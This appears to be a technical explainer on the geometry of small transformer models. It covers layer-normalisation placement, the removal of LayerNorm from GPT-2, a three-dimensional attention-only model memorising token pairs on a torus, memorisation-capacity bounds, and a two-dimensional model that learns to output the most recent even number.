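At d = 3, LN(x_i) is √3 times a unit vector at some angle θ_i in the plane orthogonal to (1, 1, 1). The head and the residual path both depend on the token only through this angle. After training, the position embeddings are constants, so the output depends only on the angles. The two angles of a two-token sequence specify a point on a torus.

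A third option, post-norm, normalises after the block adds its output to the residual stream. The original transformer used this placement. *GeoNorm* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes post-norm as an unconstrained step followed by a projection back onto the sphere. At d = 3, the final vectors lie on a circle and the decision regions are arcs of it, but the first head's inputs are not normalised. The fourth option is no normalisation, as in Mahajne and Moldwin's model, which could hardly work with LayerNorm at d = 2.

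| Placement | Input to the first head | Vector on the residual path | Drawing at d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before attention (pre-norm) | LN(x + p) | x + p | circle for the head, three coordinates for the residual path |
| After the token embedding | LN(x) + p | LN(x) + p | one angle per token |
| After the block (post-norm) | x + p | LN(x + p + head output) | three coordinates before the block, circle after it |
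| None | x + p | x + p | three coordinates throughout |

The drawback of the second placement is that the keys no longer have equal length once the positions are added. The normalised token (1.225, 0, −1.225) and its opposite, (−1.225, 0, 1.225), both have length 1.73. If we add the position vector (1, 0, −1) to each, their lengths become 3.15 and 0.32. Since the attention score is a dot product, the first token's scores can be about ten times as large as the second's at that position, whatever the query.

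Pre-norm keeps the lengths equal but mixes token and position in another way. Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024) point out in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* that a head meant to depend only on position receives p divided by the length of x + p, and that length also depends on the token. Suppose the hand-built model had RMSNorm before the head and a third token, c, with embedding (3, 0). At position 0, c's combined embedding would be (3, 1), which RMSNorm would shrink to (1.34, 0.45), reducing the position coordinate from 1 to 0.45. For the input "c b", the attention from position 1 to position 0 would fall from 94% to 89%.

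Menary and colleagues prove that token and position information stay fully separate only if each has a fixed length and the two occupy orthogonal subspaces. LayerNorm leaves only a plane at d = 3, so each would get a single line with two points on it, enough for only two tokens and two positions. A larger vocabulary makes some interference unavoidable. It is less clear how much this matters in practice, because in models trained on addition, disturbing the lengths by up to 10% made a head switch to a different token in only about 1% of cases.

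Designers of large models choose where to place layer normalisation by how well the model trains. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (Kan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that the hidden vectors of a pre-norm model can grow exponentially with depth, even with weight decay (a penalty on large weights). If the model also normalises each block's output, as Gemma 3 does, they grow at most linearly. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) keeps the residual stream itself on a sphere by replacing addition with a rotation. These concerns matter little in a one-layer model, so its designer is fairly free to choose the placement that gives the clearest drawing.

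### What normalisation does for attention

Brody and colleagues say that both the projection and the scaling also help the attention head that follows. They treat the QK matrix as part of the query, so the keys are the normalised embeddings.

The projection makes all keys orthogonal to **1**. A query parallel to **1** then has a score of zero with every key, so it attends equally to all of them. This is useful for finding the most frequent token in a sequence. Brody and colleagues tested this task on a one-layer model with one head and eight dimensions, training it from ten seeds with the projection and ten without it. With the projection, the queries gradually turned towards **1**. Without it, the models also learned the task but needed three times as many training steps. The projection makes equal attention easier to learn but isn't needed to express it, since a query of zero would also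 attend equally to all keys.

The scaling prevents what Brody and colleagues call unselectable keys, which can never receive the highest score. A key is unselectable if it lies inside the convex hull of the others, the smallest convex shape that contains them. For example, the key (0.2, 0.4) lies inside the convex hull of (2, 0), (−1, 2) and (−1, −2), because it equals 0.4 times the first plus 0.4 times the second plus 0.2 times the third. Dot products are linear, so its score is always the same weighted average of the other three scores, which can't exceed the largest of them. Even the query (1, 2), which points in the same direction as (0.2, 0.4), gives that key a score of 1 and the other three scores of 2, 3 and −5.

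If we rescale all four keys to length √2, the same query gives scores of 1.41, 1.90, −3.16 and 3.16, so the fourth key scores highest. No point on a circle or sphere lies inside the convex hull of the others, and a query pointing at a key always gives that key the highest score. A gain can stretch the circle into an ellipse, but there too no point lies inside the hull of the others.

Brody and colleagues measured how often unselectable keys occur in a four-layer language model with eight dimensions, trained on Wikipedia for 50,000 steps. Without the scaling, 51.0%, 32.2%, 34.7% and 36.8% of the keys in the four layers were unselectable. With the scaling, no keys were unselectable and the loss was lower. They report that both effects appear mainly in small models. In high dimensions a vector rarely falls inside the hull of the others, so large models mostly avoid unselectable keys.

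Moving LayerNorm to the token embedding removes part of this protection. All tokens at one position still lie on a common circle, but each position shifts its circle by a different amount. If the position vectors of the other keys surround that of one key at a large enough distance, no token at that position can get the highest score. This can't happen with only two positions, because the convex hull of two keys is a line segment and each endpoint gets the highest score for some query.

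### What a toy without normalisation lacks

Layer normalisation is non-linear. *Re-Examining LayerNorm*, a blog post from Conjecture, shows that it can fold data if a shift comes first. For example, adding 2 to the first coordinate of the points (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0) and then rescaling each to length 1 moves both outer points to (1, 0) and the middle one to (0.89, 0.45). The operation therefore acts roughly like an absolute value, separating extreme values from moderate ones. A network of width 3 in the post learned to separate two interleaved spirals with normalisation as its only non-linearity. An attention-only toy with normalisation might use it in this way, whereas one without it has only the softmax as a non-linearity.

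Without a final normalisation, the scale of the final vectors also becomes arbitrary. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) prove in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* that training then pushes the final vector outwards whenever the model already predicts the right token, because larger logits make the model more confident and lower the loss. With a final normalisation, lengthening the vector doesn't change the loss. In a drawing of a toy model without normalisation, the points' distance from the origin may therefore partly reflect how long training lasted.

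These differences would matter more if large models depended on normalisation for their predictions. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* by removing normalisation from the four GPT-2 models (124 million to 1.5 billion parameters). They replaced σ with a constant equal to its average over many tokens. This makes LayerNorm linear, so the neighbouring weights can absorb it.

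Replacing every LayerNorm at once broke the models beyond repair, so Baroni and colleagues removed them one at a time and fine-tuned the model after each removal. They first removed the LayerNorms before the MLPs, then those for the queries and keys and those for the values, and finally the one before the unembedding. An extra loss term encouraged the vectors at different positions to have similar standard deviations. For comparison, they fine-tuned the original models for the same number of steps with LayerNorm in place. The table shows the losses on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

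| GPT-2 model | Fine-tuning steps | Loss with LayerNorm | Loss without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 300 | 3.013 | 3.080 | +0.067 |
| Medium | 500 | 2.739 | 2.764 | +0.025 |
| Large | 600 | 2.624 | 2.638 | +0.014 |
| XL | 800 | 2.480 | 2.505 | +0.025 |

For the XL model, the increase of about 0.03 means that the geometric mean probability of the correct token is about 2.5% lower. Further fine-tuning did not close the gap. On the Pile, a more varied collection of text, a few sequences raised the XL model's average loss to 130, although its median loss was only 1.09. After Baroni and colleagues filtered out texts with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, the increase was again 0.025.

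The failure does not seem inevitable. Kanavalau and colleagues used a single gate to move all the LayerNorms together, gradually, from normalisation to a fixed scaling. Their XL model had a slightly higher loss on OpenWebText, 2.531, but only 2.65 on the unfiltered Pile. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) removed all 25 LayerNorms from a model of GPT-2 Small's size with a modified softmax and activation function, and the loss rose by only 0.0087. However, the model trained for 5,000 additional steps during the removal run, which may hide part of the increase.

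### What changed inside GPT-2

Removing LayerNorm made one common method of interpretation exact. Direct logit attribution estimates a head's direct effect on the logits by multiplying its output by the unembedding, with the final σ held fixed. But removing the head's output changes σ, which changes the contribution of every other component. In the original GPT-2 Small, Baroni and colleagues found that the estimate was off by an average of 49% of the true effect. Without LayerNorm the error is necessarily zero. Attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an internal vector, did not become more accurate. Its errors appear to come from other non-linearities, not from LayerNorm as researchers had suspected.

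Removing LayerNorm also changed some of the models' behaviour. In GPT-2 Medium with LayerNorm, the vector at the first position grows to a length of about 3,600, nearly ten times as long as the others. Without LayerNorm, its length stayed between about 300 and 500. The share of heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention fell only from 55.3% to 45.3%, so the vector's length explains at most part of the attention it receives.

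The models without LayerNorm were also overconfident. Baroni and colleagues trace part of this to "confidence neurons" in the last MLP, which affect all logits almost equally. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so these neurons can lower confidence only by lengthening the final vector, which makes LayerNorm shrink everything else. Once σ was constant, disabling the three strongest confidence neurons had no effect on the loss.

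A toy transformer without normalisation can still be a fair model of how a head selects and copies information, since GPT-2 does this almost as well after its normalisation is removed. It is a poor model of how a network regulates its confidence or why some vectors become very long. The GPT-2 results are limited evidence about such toys, because those models learned their solutions with normalisation before it was removed, whereas a toy without it has to find one from the start. Kanavalau and colleagues came closer to the toy's situation by training models with 1 to 30 million parameters on simple children's stories and fading out normalisation during training. This raised the final loss by 0.8% to 1.8%. Even these models had normalisation fully active for the first steps.

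## Two tokens on a torus: a memorising model in three dimensions

A 2024 model trained by an intern at Paris Dauphine University is the subject of a blog post. The small model moves LayerNorm to directly after the token embedding, so that each token becomes a point on a circle. Earlier research had found that large models store most of their facts in their MLPs. The intern left out the MLP to see whether an attention layer can also memorise, and whether a drawing would show how.

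### A table of 25 answers

The model has one layer, three heads, a vocabulary of five tokens and a sequence length of two. Both d and d_h are 3. The model has to predict an arbitrary next token for each of the 25 ordered pairs of tokens. All 25 pairs appear in the training data, so accuracy measures only memory. The model has 144 parameters: 15 for the tokens, 6 for the positions, 15 for the unembedding and 36 for each head.

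Let θ_1 and θ_2 be the angles of the tokens at positions 1 and 2. Together they specify a point in a square whose sides run from 0° to 360°. Since 360° is the same angle as 0°, the left edge of the square joins the right edge and the top joins the bottom, which turns the square into a torus. The intern gave each of the five possible answers a colour and painted every point in the colour of the model's top answer, more intensely where the model gave that answer a higher probability.

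The model uses the same five angles at both positions, so the 25 real inputs form a grid on this square, and the five angles determine the positions of all 25 points. If training changes the angle of one token, a whole row and a whole column of the grid move, nine points in total. The model therefore can't move a single pair into a region of the right colour without also moving eight others.

The coloured regions have intricate boundaries, which the intern attributes mainly to the attention patterns. But training only uses the colours at the 25 grid points. Everywhere else, the picture shows what the model would do with tokens it doesn't have, so a complicated boundary between two grid points may serve no purpose.

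### The attention weight as a sum of waves

The model makes its prediction at position 2, so each head only has to divide its attention between two positions. Let u_1 and u_2 be the normalised token embeddings, and let e_1 = u_1 + p_1 and e_2 = u_2 + p_2 be their sums with the position embeddings. The head's score for position 1 is e_2^T W_QK e_1, and its score for position 2 is e_2^T W_QK e_2 (W_QK can absorb the division by √d_h). With two scores, the softmax becomes a logistic function of their difference D. The attention weight on position 1 is

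α = 1 / (1 + exp(−D)),  D = e_2^T W_QK (e_1 − e_2)

The head divides its attention equally where D = 0, and gives position 1 about 95% where D = 3. Substituting the sums gives

D = u_2^T W_QK u_1 − u_2^T W_QK u_2 + p_2^T W_QK u_1 + u_2^T W_QK (p_1 − p_2) − p_2^T W_QK u_2 + p_2^T W_QK (p_1 − p_2)

On two perpendicular axes in the plane of the circle, each u has the coordinates √3 cos θ and √3 sin θ. A product that contains one u is therefore a combination of the sine and cosine of one angle. A product of two u's contains terms such as cos θ_1 cos θ_2, which equals half of cos(θ_1 − θ_2) plus half of cos(θ_1 + θ_2). The score difference is thus a trigonometric polynomial, a sum of waves across the square:

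| Source in the formula | Waves | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Position with position | constant | 1 |
| Position 2 with the token at position 1 | cos θ_1, sin θ_1 | 2 |
| Positions with the token at position 2 | cos θ_2, sin θ_2 | 2 |
| Token at position 2 with the token at position 1 | cos and sin of θ_1 + θ_2 and of θ_1 − θ_2 | 4 |
| Token at position 2 with itself | cos 2θ_2, sin 2θ_2 (and part of the constant) | 2 |

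This makes 11 terms, as the intern reports, but only nine of their coefficients are free. Setting θ_1 = θ_2 in the product of u_2 with u_1 gives the product of u_2 with itself, which enters with a minus sign. The coefficients of cos 2θ_2 and sin 2θ_2 are therefore the negatives of those of cos(θ_1 + θ_2) and sin(θ_1 + θ_2).

W_QK also has nine entries. All nine matter only because the position embeddings need not lie in the plane of the circle. If p_1 and p_2 both lay in that plane, only a 2 × 2 block of W_QK would matter, and a head would have four free coefficients.

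A simple case adds a third axis perpendicular to the plane, so a token has the coordinates √3 (cos θ, sin θ, 0). Let p_1 = (0, 0, 2), p_2 = (0, 0, 1) and W_QK be the identity matrix. The score for position 1 is 3 cos(θ_1 − θ_2) + 2 and the score for position 2 is 4, so D = 3 cos(θ_1 − θ_2) − 2. If the five tokens are evenly spaced, 72° apart, the head detects repetition, giving position 1 a weight of 73% when the tokens are the same, 25% when they are neighbours on the circle and 1% when they are further apart. On the square, the boundary where D = 0 consists of two diagonal lines, one on each side of the line θ_1 = θ_2.

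A trained head can use all nine coefficients, and its boundary can be a much more complicated curve. The intern found these curves hard to reduce to any simple mathematical object. Heads with d_h = 1 are easier to understand. Their QK matrix is the product of a single query vector q and a single key vector k, so the score difference factorises:

D = (q · e_2) × (k · e_1 − k · e_2)

Such a head has five free parameters, and its formula has seven terms when written with shifted cosines. The boundary consists of the points where either factor is zero. The query factor depends only on θ_2, so it contributes at most two straight lines across the square. The key factor contributes a curve, which becomes a pair of diagonals when k has the same dot product with both position embeddings.

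### From the attention weight to an answer

Adding the outputs of the three heads to the residual stream gives the final vector

z = (I + Σ_h W_OV^h) e_2 + Σ_h α_h W_OV^h (e_1 − e_2)

where I is the identity matrix. If the attention weights α_h were constants, z would be a vector that depends only on the token at position 1 plus a vector that depends only on the token at position 2. The logits would then be sums of the same kind, and such sums can't represent every table. Suppose the pairs "a c" and "b d" have the answer X, while "a d" and "b c" have the answer Y. The logit of X minus that of Y must be positive for "a c" and "b d" and negative for the others. But when each token makes a fixed contribution, the differences for "a c" and "b d" add up to the same total as those for "a d" and "b c".

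A table of 25 random answers contains 3.2 such crossed patterns on average, since there are 100 ways to choose two rows and two columns and each gives a crossed pattern with probability 0.032. To store a typical table completely, the heads therefore have to vary their attention from pair to pair.

The intern drew this step by replacing the softmax with a hard choice, so that each head attends entirely to the position with the higher score, and used the three coordinates of each vector as the amounts of red, green and blue. For one head, the position part of the average appears as two flat colours that meet at the boundary where D = 0. The token part has the same boundary, but its colours vary periodically with θ_1 on one side and with θ_2 on the other. With the softmax restored, the colours blend at the boundary.

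The OV matrix changes the colours but not the boundary, and the sum of the three heads has all their boundaries. With hard attention, the heads have eight combinations of choices, so the square divides into patches of at most eight types. Within each type, every token makes a fixed contribution, as with constant attention. The QK matrices determine the shapes of the patches, and the OV matrices determine what the model computes inside them. A crossed pattern is only possible if its four pairs fall into patches of different types.

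The unembedding then selects the answer. It has no bias, so doubling z doubles every logit and leaves the top answer unchanged. Only the direction of z matters, and the intern drew these directions as points on a sphere. The decision regions are weighted Voronoi cells because the five unembedding vectors differ in length, and longer vectors have larger regions. If the lengths were equal, each direction would belong to the nearest vector, and the cells would be ordinary Voronoi cells. For example, the boundary between (2, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) crosses the arc joining their directions 63° from the longer vector and 27° from the shorter one. All boundaries are arcs of great circles.

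On the sphere, the 25 inputs no longer form a grid, because the attention layer has moved them towards the cells of their answers. Each step of that movement has an exact formula and a picture, but the intern could not turn the pictures into an algorithm. Neither the boundaries nor the colours of the summed heads recognisably matched the final regions. This was difficult partly because the colours lack meaning. A colour scheme for three-dimensional space should be linear, so that adding two vectors adds their colours, and it should also show which answer a vector favours, but the intern knew of none that does both. Drawing the attention layer's output as a deformed torus in space fits well with the cells on the sphere but doesn't explain the deformation.

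### Testing whether the heads divide the table

The model would be easier to understand if each head stored the answers for its own share of the pairs. Mahdavi, Liao and Thrampoulidis (2023) prove in *Memorization Capacity of Multi-Head Attention in Transformers* that heads can work this way. They build an attention layer one head at a time and assign each new head a new set of examples. They make the new head's scores on the earlier examples so large that its softmax saturates, which keeps its attention on one token in those examples, whatever adjustments the new examples require.

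The intern looked for this division in the trained model in three ways. The first was to remove two of the three heads and test the predictions of the one that remained. If the division were clean, the heads would be right about different pairs and their accuracies would add up to 100%, but they did not. This is weak evidence against a division, because no head had learned to predict alone. The total is also hard to interpret, since a head that stores nothing still gets about a fifth of the pairs right by chance.

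Next, the intern mixed the heads in varying proportions. The three weights were non-negative and added up to one, so each mixture corresponds to a point in a triangle, with a single head at each corner and an equal mixture at the centre. Over all 25 pairs, accuracy was highest at the centre, where the heads have the same proportions as in training. For pairs with the same answer, the pattern varied with the seed. In some cases one corner had the highest accuracy, which suggests that one head stored those answers. In others two corners did, which would make the third head unnecessary. Sometimes accuracy peaked between two corners, as if two heads stored the answers jointly. Some triangles had no recognisable pattern. Each answer has only about five pairs on average, so a single pair can change the accuracy by 20 percentage points.

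For one pair, the logits are linear in the weights, so the mixtures that give the right answer form a convex region of the triangle. If two heads are each right alone, every mixture of those two is right as well. The region can also miss all the corners, in which case no head is right alone but some mixture is. Suppose the right answer is X, and one head gives the answers X, Y and Z the logits 2, 3 and −5, while another gives them 2, −5 and 3. The heads alone predict Y and Z, but their logits sum to 4, −2 and −2, so together they predict X.

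In the last test, the intern trained the heads one after another, freezing each before starting the next, hoping that later heads would learn the pairs that earlier ones had missed. This worked less well than training all heads together, and the intern concluded that dividing the pairs among heads is not optimal and that ordinary training won't lead to it. The result only partly supports these conclusions. A head trained alone is optimised to fit all 25 pairs, so it may settle on a compromise that is hard for later heads to correct. The first head also trained for longer than the others. Assigning each head its own pairs in advance would have been a more direct test.

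### Twelve guaranteed pairs

Chevaleyre, who supervised the internship, also co-wrote *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers* (Dana, Pydi and Chevaleyre, 2025), which proves that a one-layer attention-only transformer can memorise any Hd_h + d associations between a sequence and its next token, provided d_h is at most d. For the torus model, this is 3 × 3 + 3 = 12 of the 25 pairs.

The proof turns memorisation into a system of linear equations. It assigns each sequence a target vector that gives the right answer, and the unknowns are the output matrices, which must make the model produce every target exactly. Stacking the heads' value vectors gives Hd_h numbers per sequence. The residual path adds another d, because it acts like a head of dimension d that attends only to its own position. If the stacked vectors of all the sequences are linearly independent, the equations have a solution.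 At most Hd_h + d vectors of this length can be independent, which gives the formula. In the torus model, the output matrices and the residual path together have 36 adjustable numbers, exactly enough to set three coordinates for each of 12 sequences.

Dana and colleagues then show that attention can make the vectors independent by adding one head at a time. If a new head could not add enough independent directions, some fixed weighted sum of its outputs over the sequences would be zero for every possible QK matrix. They expand the softmax to write this sum as a series of exponentials with different exponents. The series is zero for every matrix only if all its coefficients are zero, and a suitable choice of embeddings rules that out.

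In this construction, attention only has to make the sequences distinguishable, and a QK matrix of rank one is enough for that. The output matrices store all the pairs. They are found by solving for all the sequences at once, so no head has its own share. The method also gives a better guarantee than the H(r − 1) + 1 examples of Mahdavi and colleagues, where r is the smaller of the sequence length and d_h. Their bound would guarantee only 4 examples for the torus model, and it requires any two examples to have linearly independent query vectors, which they don't when several pairs end in the same token.

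If the model guesses the remaining 13 pairs, it gets a fifth of them right, so the guaranteed average accuracy is 58%. There are good reasons to expect it to memorise more than 12 pairs. The proof makes each final vector equal an exact target, but the answer is correct if the vector is anywhere in the right decision region. The proof also has to work for every possible table, and it uses the QK matrices and embeddings only to keep the sequences apart, whereas training can adapt them to the answers in a particular table.

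Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) show in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* how much the first of these points can matter. They store each association as the outer product of an output vector and an input vector, and add these products into one matrix. With random vectors the associations interfere with one another, but recall is still correct as long as the right output scores highest. A d × d matrix can then hold a number of associations proportional to d², up to logarithmic factors, instead of d. For a one-layer attention-only transformer that recalls facts about subjects and relations, they prove a capacity proportional to Hdd_h, again up to logarithmic factors and provided that the dimensions are large enough. This result gives no precise prediction at d = 3, but it shows that Hd_h + d becomes a serious underestimate as d grows.

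### Measured capacity

Dana and colleagues also measured how many token pairs a trained model memorises. They used the same kind of task, with random answers for all pairs, and averaged five runs per setting. They estimated the number of memorised pairs from the accuracy, and the table shows how it grew.

| What varied | What stayed fixed | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Number of heads H | N = 50, d = 10, d_h = 10 | linear, much steeper than guaranteed |
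| Head dimension d_h | N = 50, d = 10, H = 20 | quadratic |
| Head dimension d_h | N = 200, d = 50 | linear |
| Embedding dimension d | N = 50, d_h = 10, H = 20 | steeper up to d = 10 than beyond |
| Number of heads H | N = 10, d = 2 | linear, about 1.3 times the guaranteed slope |

The linear growth with H agrees with the theory. The effect of d_h is less clear, because capacity grew quadratically with d_h at d = 10 but linearly at d = 50. Dana and colleagues suspect that training difficulties in low dimensions made the growth look quadratic, but they did not investigate. If the linear result is correct, capacity grows roughly as Hdd_h for heads of full width, as in the formula of Nichani and colleagues.

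The experiment with d = 2 comes closest to the torus model, but its head dimension d_h is given as 5 in the text and 2 in the caption of the graph. A head can't use more dimensions than the embedding has, so if d_h was 5, the true guarantee per head was 2 pairs instead of 5, and the measured slope was more than three times that guarantee. In the torus model, three heads would store about 15 pairs with a factor of 1.3, and could store all 25 with a factor of 3.25. Both estimates are rough extrapolations from a model with a different vocabulary and dimension.

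With the same number of parameters, an attention-only model memorised more than a model with one head and an MLP. Dana and colleagues attribute this to the MLP being harder to train, and expect the reverse in large language models. In theory, MLPs allow much more compact storage. Kajitsuka and Sato (2025), in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, prove that a full transformer can memorise the labels of T sequences with a number of parameters that grows only as the square root of T, up to logarithmic factors. Nichani and colleagues note that constructions of this type need more bits per parameter as T grows, so the total number of bits still grows in proportion to T.

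### Two dimensions for answers, N − 1 for distributions

The embedding dimension limits memory in another way, which adding heads cannot overcome. The unembedding receives only one vector with d coordinates. Dana and colleagues ask what a model could store if this vector could be set separately for every sequence.

If each sequence has one fixed answer, two dimensions are enough for any vocabulary. The N unembedding vectors can be spaced evenly on a circle of radius 1, with each sequence mapped to the vector of its answer, multiplied by a factor λ. The right answer has logit λ, and a token at angle φ from it has the smaller logit λ cos φ. With five tokens and λ = 10, the nearest tokens have a logit of 3.09, and the right answer gets a probability of 99.8%. Increasing λ brings the probability as close to 100% as desired. With 50,000 tokens, neighbours are so close together that λ would have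 to be about a billion for the right answer's logit to exceed theirs by 8. The torus model has a third dimension only because LayerNorm would reduce two-dimensional tokens to two points.

Natural text often has several possible continuations, and a language model has to learn their probabilities, which is a much stricter requirement. With three tokens and d = 1, the final vector is a single number h, and the log of the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities is h times a constant for that pair. If one context gives the tokens probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the last two must have the same unembedding, so they are equally likely in every context.

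In general, N probabilities are determined by N − 1 log-ratios, which are linear functions of the d coordinates. If d is at least N − 1, a suitable vector exists for every distribution. If d is smaller, there are always sets of distributions that the model can't match, whatever comes before the unembedding. The torus model would need d = 4 to guarantee a match, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has many more tokens than dimensions, is also far below N − 1. Such models can only approximate, and Dana and colleagues prove that an attention-only model with enough heads comes arbitrarily close to the best approximation that its dimension allows.

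The number of parameters sets a separate limit. *Next-token prediction capacity* (Madden, Fox and Thrampoulidis, 2024) proves that a model with k parameters can match arbitrary distributions for at most k/(N − 1) contexts. The torus model has 144 parameters, which would allow 36 contexts. However, its heads depend only on the products W_QK and W_OV, and LayerNorm leaves one angle per token, so no more than 80 numbers affect the output. This reduces the limit to 20 contexts, fewer than the 25 pairs. Neither limit applies when the model only has to memorise a table of fixed answers.

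### Why no algorithm appeared

The intern suggests that random data may have no structure for the model to reflect, or that the best solution may be messy. Randomness alone is not a sufficient explanation, because Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer with an MLP on random facts and found a readable solution. Each fact links a subject and a relation to an answer, such as "Anna" and "birthplace" to "London", and the pairing of subjects and answers is random for each relation. In the trained model, a subject's embedding was approximately a sum of vectors for its answers, one for each relation, and the MLP selected the answer for the given relation.

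They tested this by freezing the MLP and replacing the subject embeddings with new ones, constructed the same way for a different set of random facts. The model answered correctly without further training. The MLP had therefore learned a general method of selection, while the facts were in the embeddings. Ravfogel and colleagues also prove that attention can replace the MLP, with one head per relation, so heads can have understandable roles even when the facts are random.

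The torus model has too few dimensions for this solution. If the token at position 2 is treated as the relation, there are five relations, and each token at position 1 needs an embedding that contains five separate answers. Ravfogel and colleagues find that the required dimension grows in proportion to the number of relations times the logarithm of the number of subjects. In the torus model, a token has only one angle, which would have to encode all five answers. LayerNorm's placement makes the model easy to draw but removes the space in which a readable arrangement could develop.

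A shortage of parameters is harder to establish. The intern thinks training the heads in sequence worked poorly because there were too few of them, and estimates that N²/d heads, or about nine, would be enough for each to store its own pairs. Dana and colleagues' guarantee covers all 25 pairs with eight heads. But 25 random answers from a vocabulary of five contain only 58 bits of information, or 0.4 bits per parameter. Boris the Brave's *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* (2025) describes a different small model that learned a random table of bits at about 2 bits per parameter. The number of parameters therefore doesn't seem to be the obstacle in itself, although training may not use them well. In later experiments on random answers to pairs of tokens, nearly every variant with learned attention memorised fewer pairs than models that always gave both tokens equal weight. Learned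 attention can also give equal weights, so the difference must come from training.

The method probably contributed too, because the intern looked for structure head by head. All three heads can write to all three dimensions of the residual stream, and only their sum affects the answer. Nothing in training keeps their contributions separate, so the intern suggests adding a penalty that encourages heads to specialise. Boris the Brave found a similar spread in the other model, where the solution involved all the neurons. The best method Boris the Brave could build by hand stored 1.58 bits per parameter, so part of what the trained model does remains unexplained.

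Instead of looking for patterns in trained weights, one can construct weights by hand. A construction that matches a trained model's capacity is at least a candidate explanation of how that model works. In Hazy Research's *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026), constructed MLPs needed 6 to 10 times as many parameters as trained ones to store the same facts. A simpler experiment, which would help separate the explanations for the torus model, is to train it on a regular table such as addition modulo 5 (the remainder of the sum after division by 5). The 25 pairs, the 144 parameters and the drawings would stay the same, so if an algorithm became visible, the random answers would be at least part of the reason none appeared before.

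## Finding the last even number: a model with two-dimensional embeddings

The torus model had to memorise random answers, and drawings of it revealed no algorithm. Mahajne and Moldwin gave their two-dimensional model a rule to learn instead. After each plus sign, it must output the most recent even number. They argue that the arrangement of points and boundaries after training can be read as a step-by-step procedure for following this rule.

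### The rule and the data

The tokens are the integers 0 to 10 and the plus sign. Any token may follow a number, but the token after a plus sign must be the last even number before it. For example, the token after "5 3 8 7 +" must be 8. To predict this token, the model has to ignore odd numbers and prefer later even numbers to earlier ones.

Mahajne and Moldwin generated 2,000 training sequences of 20 to 50 tokens. After a number, their generator writes a plus sign with probability 0.3 and otherwise picks one of the 11 numbers at random, so each number has a probability of 6.4%. After a plus sign, it writes the most recent even number. Plus signs make up 23% of the tokens, not the 30% they report, because two plus signs almost never occur in a row. The 23% comes from solving p = 0.3(1 − p), where p is the share of plus signs. Even numbers make up 52% of the tokens and odd numbers 24%.

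The model reads only eight tokens at a time, so the answer may lie outside its window. The token before a plus sign is odd with probability 0.7 × 5/11, or 32%, and so is each token before an odd number. A plus sign at the last position therefore has only odd numbers before it in 0.03% of cases, compared with 32% at position 1, and a plus sign at position 0 has nothing before it. If the windows start at random points in the sequences, about 18% of all plus signs have no visible answer. Even a perfect model would have to guess in these cases and would get about 15% of all plus signs wrong, so the near-zero error that Mahajne and Moldwin report presumably excludes them.

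### 250 parameters

The layer shapes give the number of parameters, assuming that both layers of the MLP have biases, as is standard.

| Part | Shape | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | 12 × 2 | 24 |
| Position embeddings | 8 × 2 | 16 |
| W_Q, W_K and W_V | three matrices of 2 × 2 | 12 |
| First MLP layer | 2 × 32, plus 32 biases | 96 |
| Second MLP layer | 32 × 2, plus 2 biases | 66 |
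| Unembedding | 2 × 12, plus 12 biases | 36 |
| Total | | 250 |

The single head has 12 parameters, while the MLP has 162, or 65% of the total. This is close to the MLP's share in a standard transformer.

Mahajne and Moldwin trained the model for 20,000 steps with the AdamW optimiser, a learning rate of 0.001, a weight decay of 0.01 and batches of eight windows. A run takes 10 to 15 minutes on a laptop without a graphics processor. They saved the model every 100 steps so they could animate how each drawing developed.

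After training, the model almost always outputs the right number after a plus sign, including on held-out data. It cannot have done this by memorising windows, because there are 19 million possible sequences of seven numbers before a plus sign and the training set contains only about 70,000 tokens.

### Even numbers apart, odd numbers together

The token embeddings form three groups. The six even numbers are spread out at the top of the plane, the five odd numbers sit close together in the centre, and the plus sign is far from both. Because the residual stream has no privileged basis, "top" and "centre" only describe the groups' positions relative to one another.

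Mahajne and Moldwin attribute the spacing to the task, in which the identity of an even number matters more than that of an odd one. The data generator supports this explanation, because no prediction depends on which odd number occurred. A model could therefore give all five odd numbers the same embedding without losing accuracy. The even numbers need distinct embeddings because the head has to pass on which one it found. The task thus requires only eight different token embeddings: six for the even numbers, one for all the odd numbers and one for the plus sign.

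The position embeddings run in order from position 0 at the bottom to position 7 at the top. Adding them to a token's embedding gives eight points, one per position, in the plot of the 96 combined embeddings. These eight points are close together compared with the distances between the token groups, so the groups remain recognisable.

### How a plus sign selects a number

In the plot of queries and keys, the queries of the eight plus signs form a tight line, well away from the queries of the numbers. The keys of the even numbers are closest to this line, and the keys of the odd numbers are far from it. For each even number, keys at later positions are closer to the line.

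Closeness is only a rough guide to attention, because the score is a dot product. For the query (3, 0), the key (3, 0) is at distance zero and scores 9, while the key (6, 4) is at distance 5 and scores 18. For a given query, the score depends on how far a key extends in the query's direction. Mahajne and Moldwin therefore also shade the plane by each point's dot product with a single query, the plus sign at position 5. Even numbers at position 7 score highest, but the causal mask excludes them, so the latest even number before the plus sign has the highest remaining score.

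The drawing can be turned into conditions on the scores. Each key is the sum of a token part and a position part, so the undivided score splits in the same way:

q_i · k_j = q_i · W_K x_j + q_i · W_K p_j

Suppose that, after division by √2, the attention score rises by r with each position and is higher for an even number than for an odd number at the same position. If the token part of the score is the same for all even numbers, the most recent one gets at least 1 − e^(−r) of the attention that goes to even numbers, which is 86% for r = 2 and 95% for r = 3. If the token parts for two even numbers in adjacent positions differ by more than r, the head can give more attention to the earlier one.

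The gap g must outweigh the ladder. When an even number at position 0 is followed by six odd numbers, the last odd number gains an advantage of 6r from its position, so g must be greater than 6r. The keys of plus signs must also score low, including the key of the plus sign whose query is being used, because the mask lets each position attend to itself.

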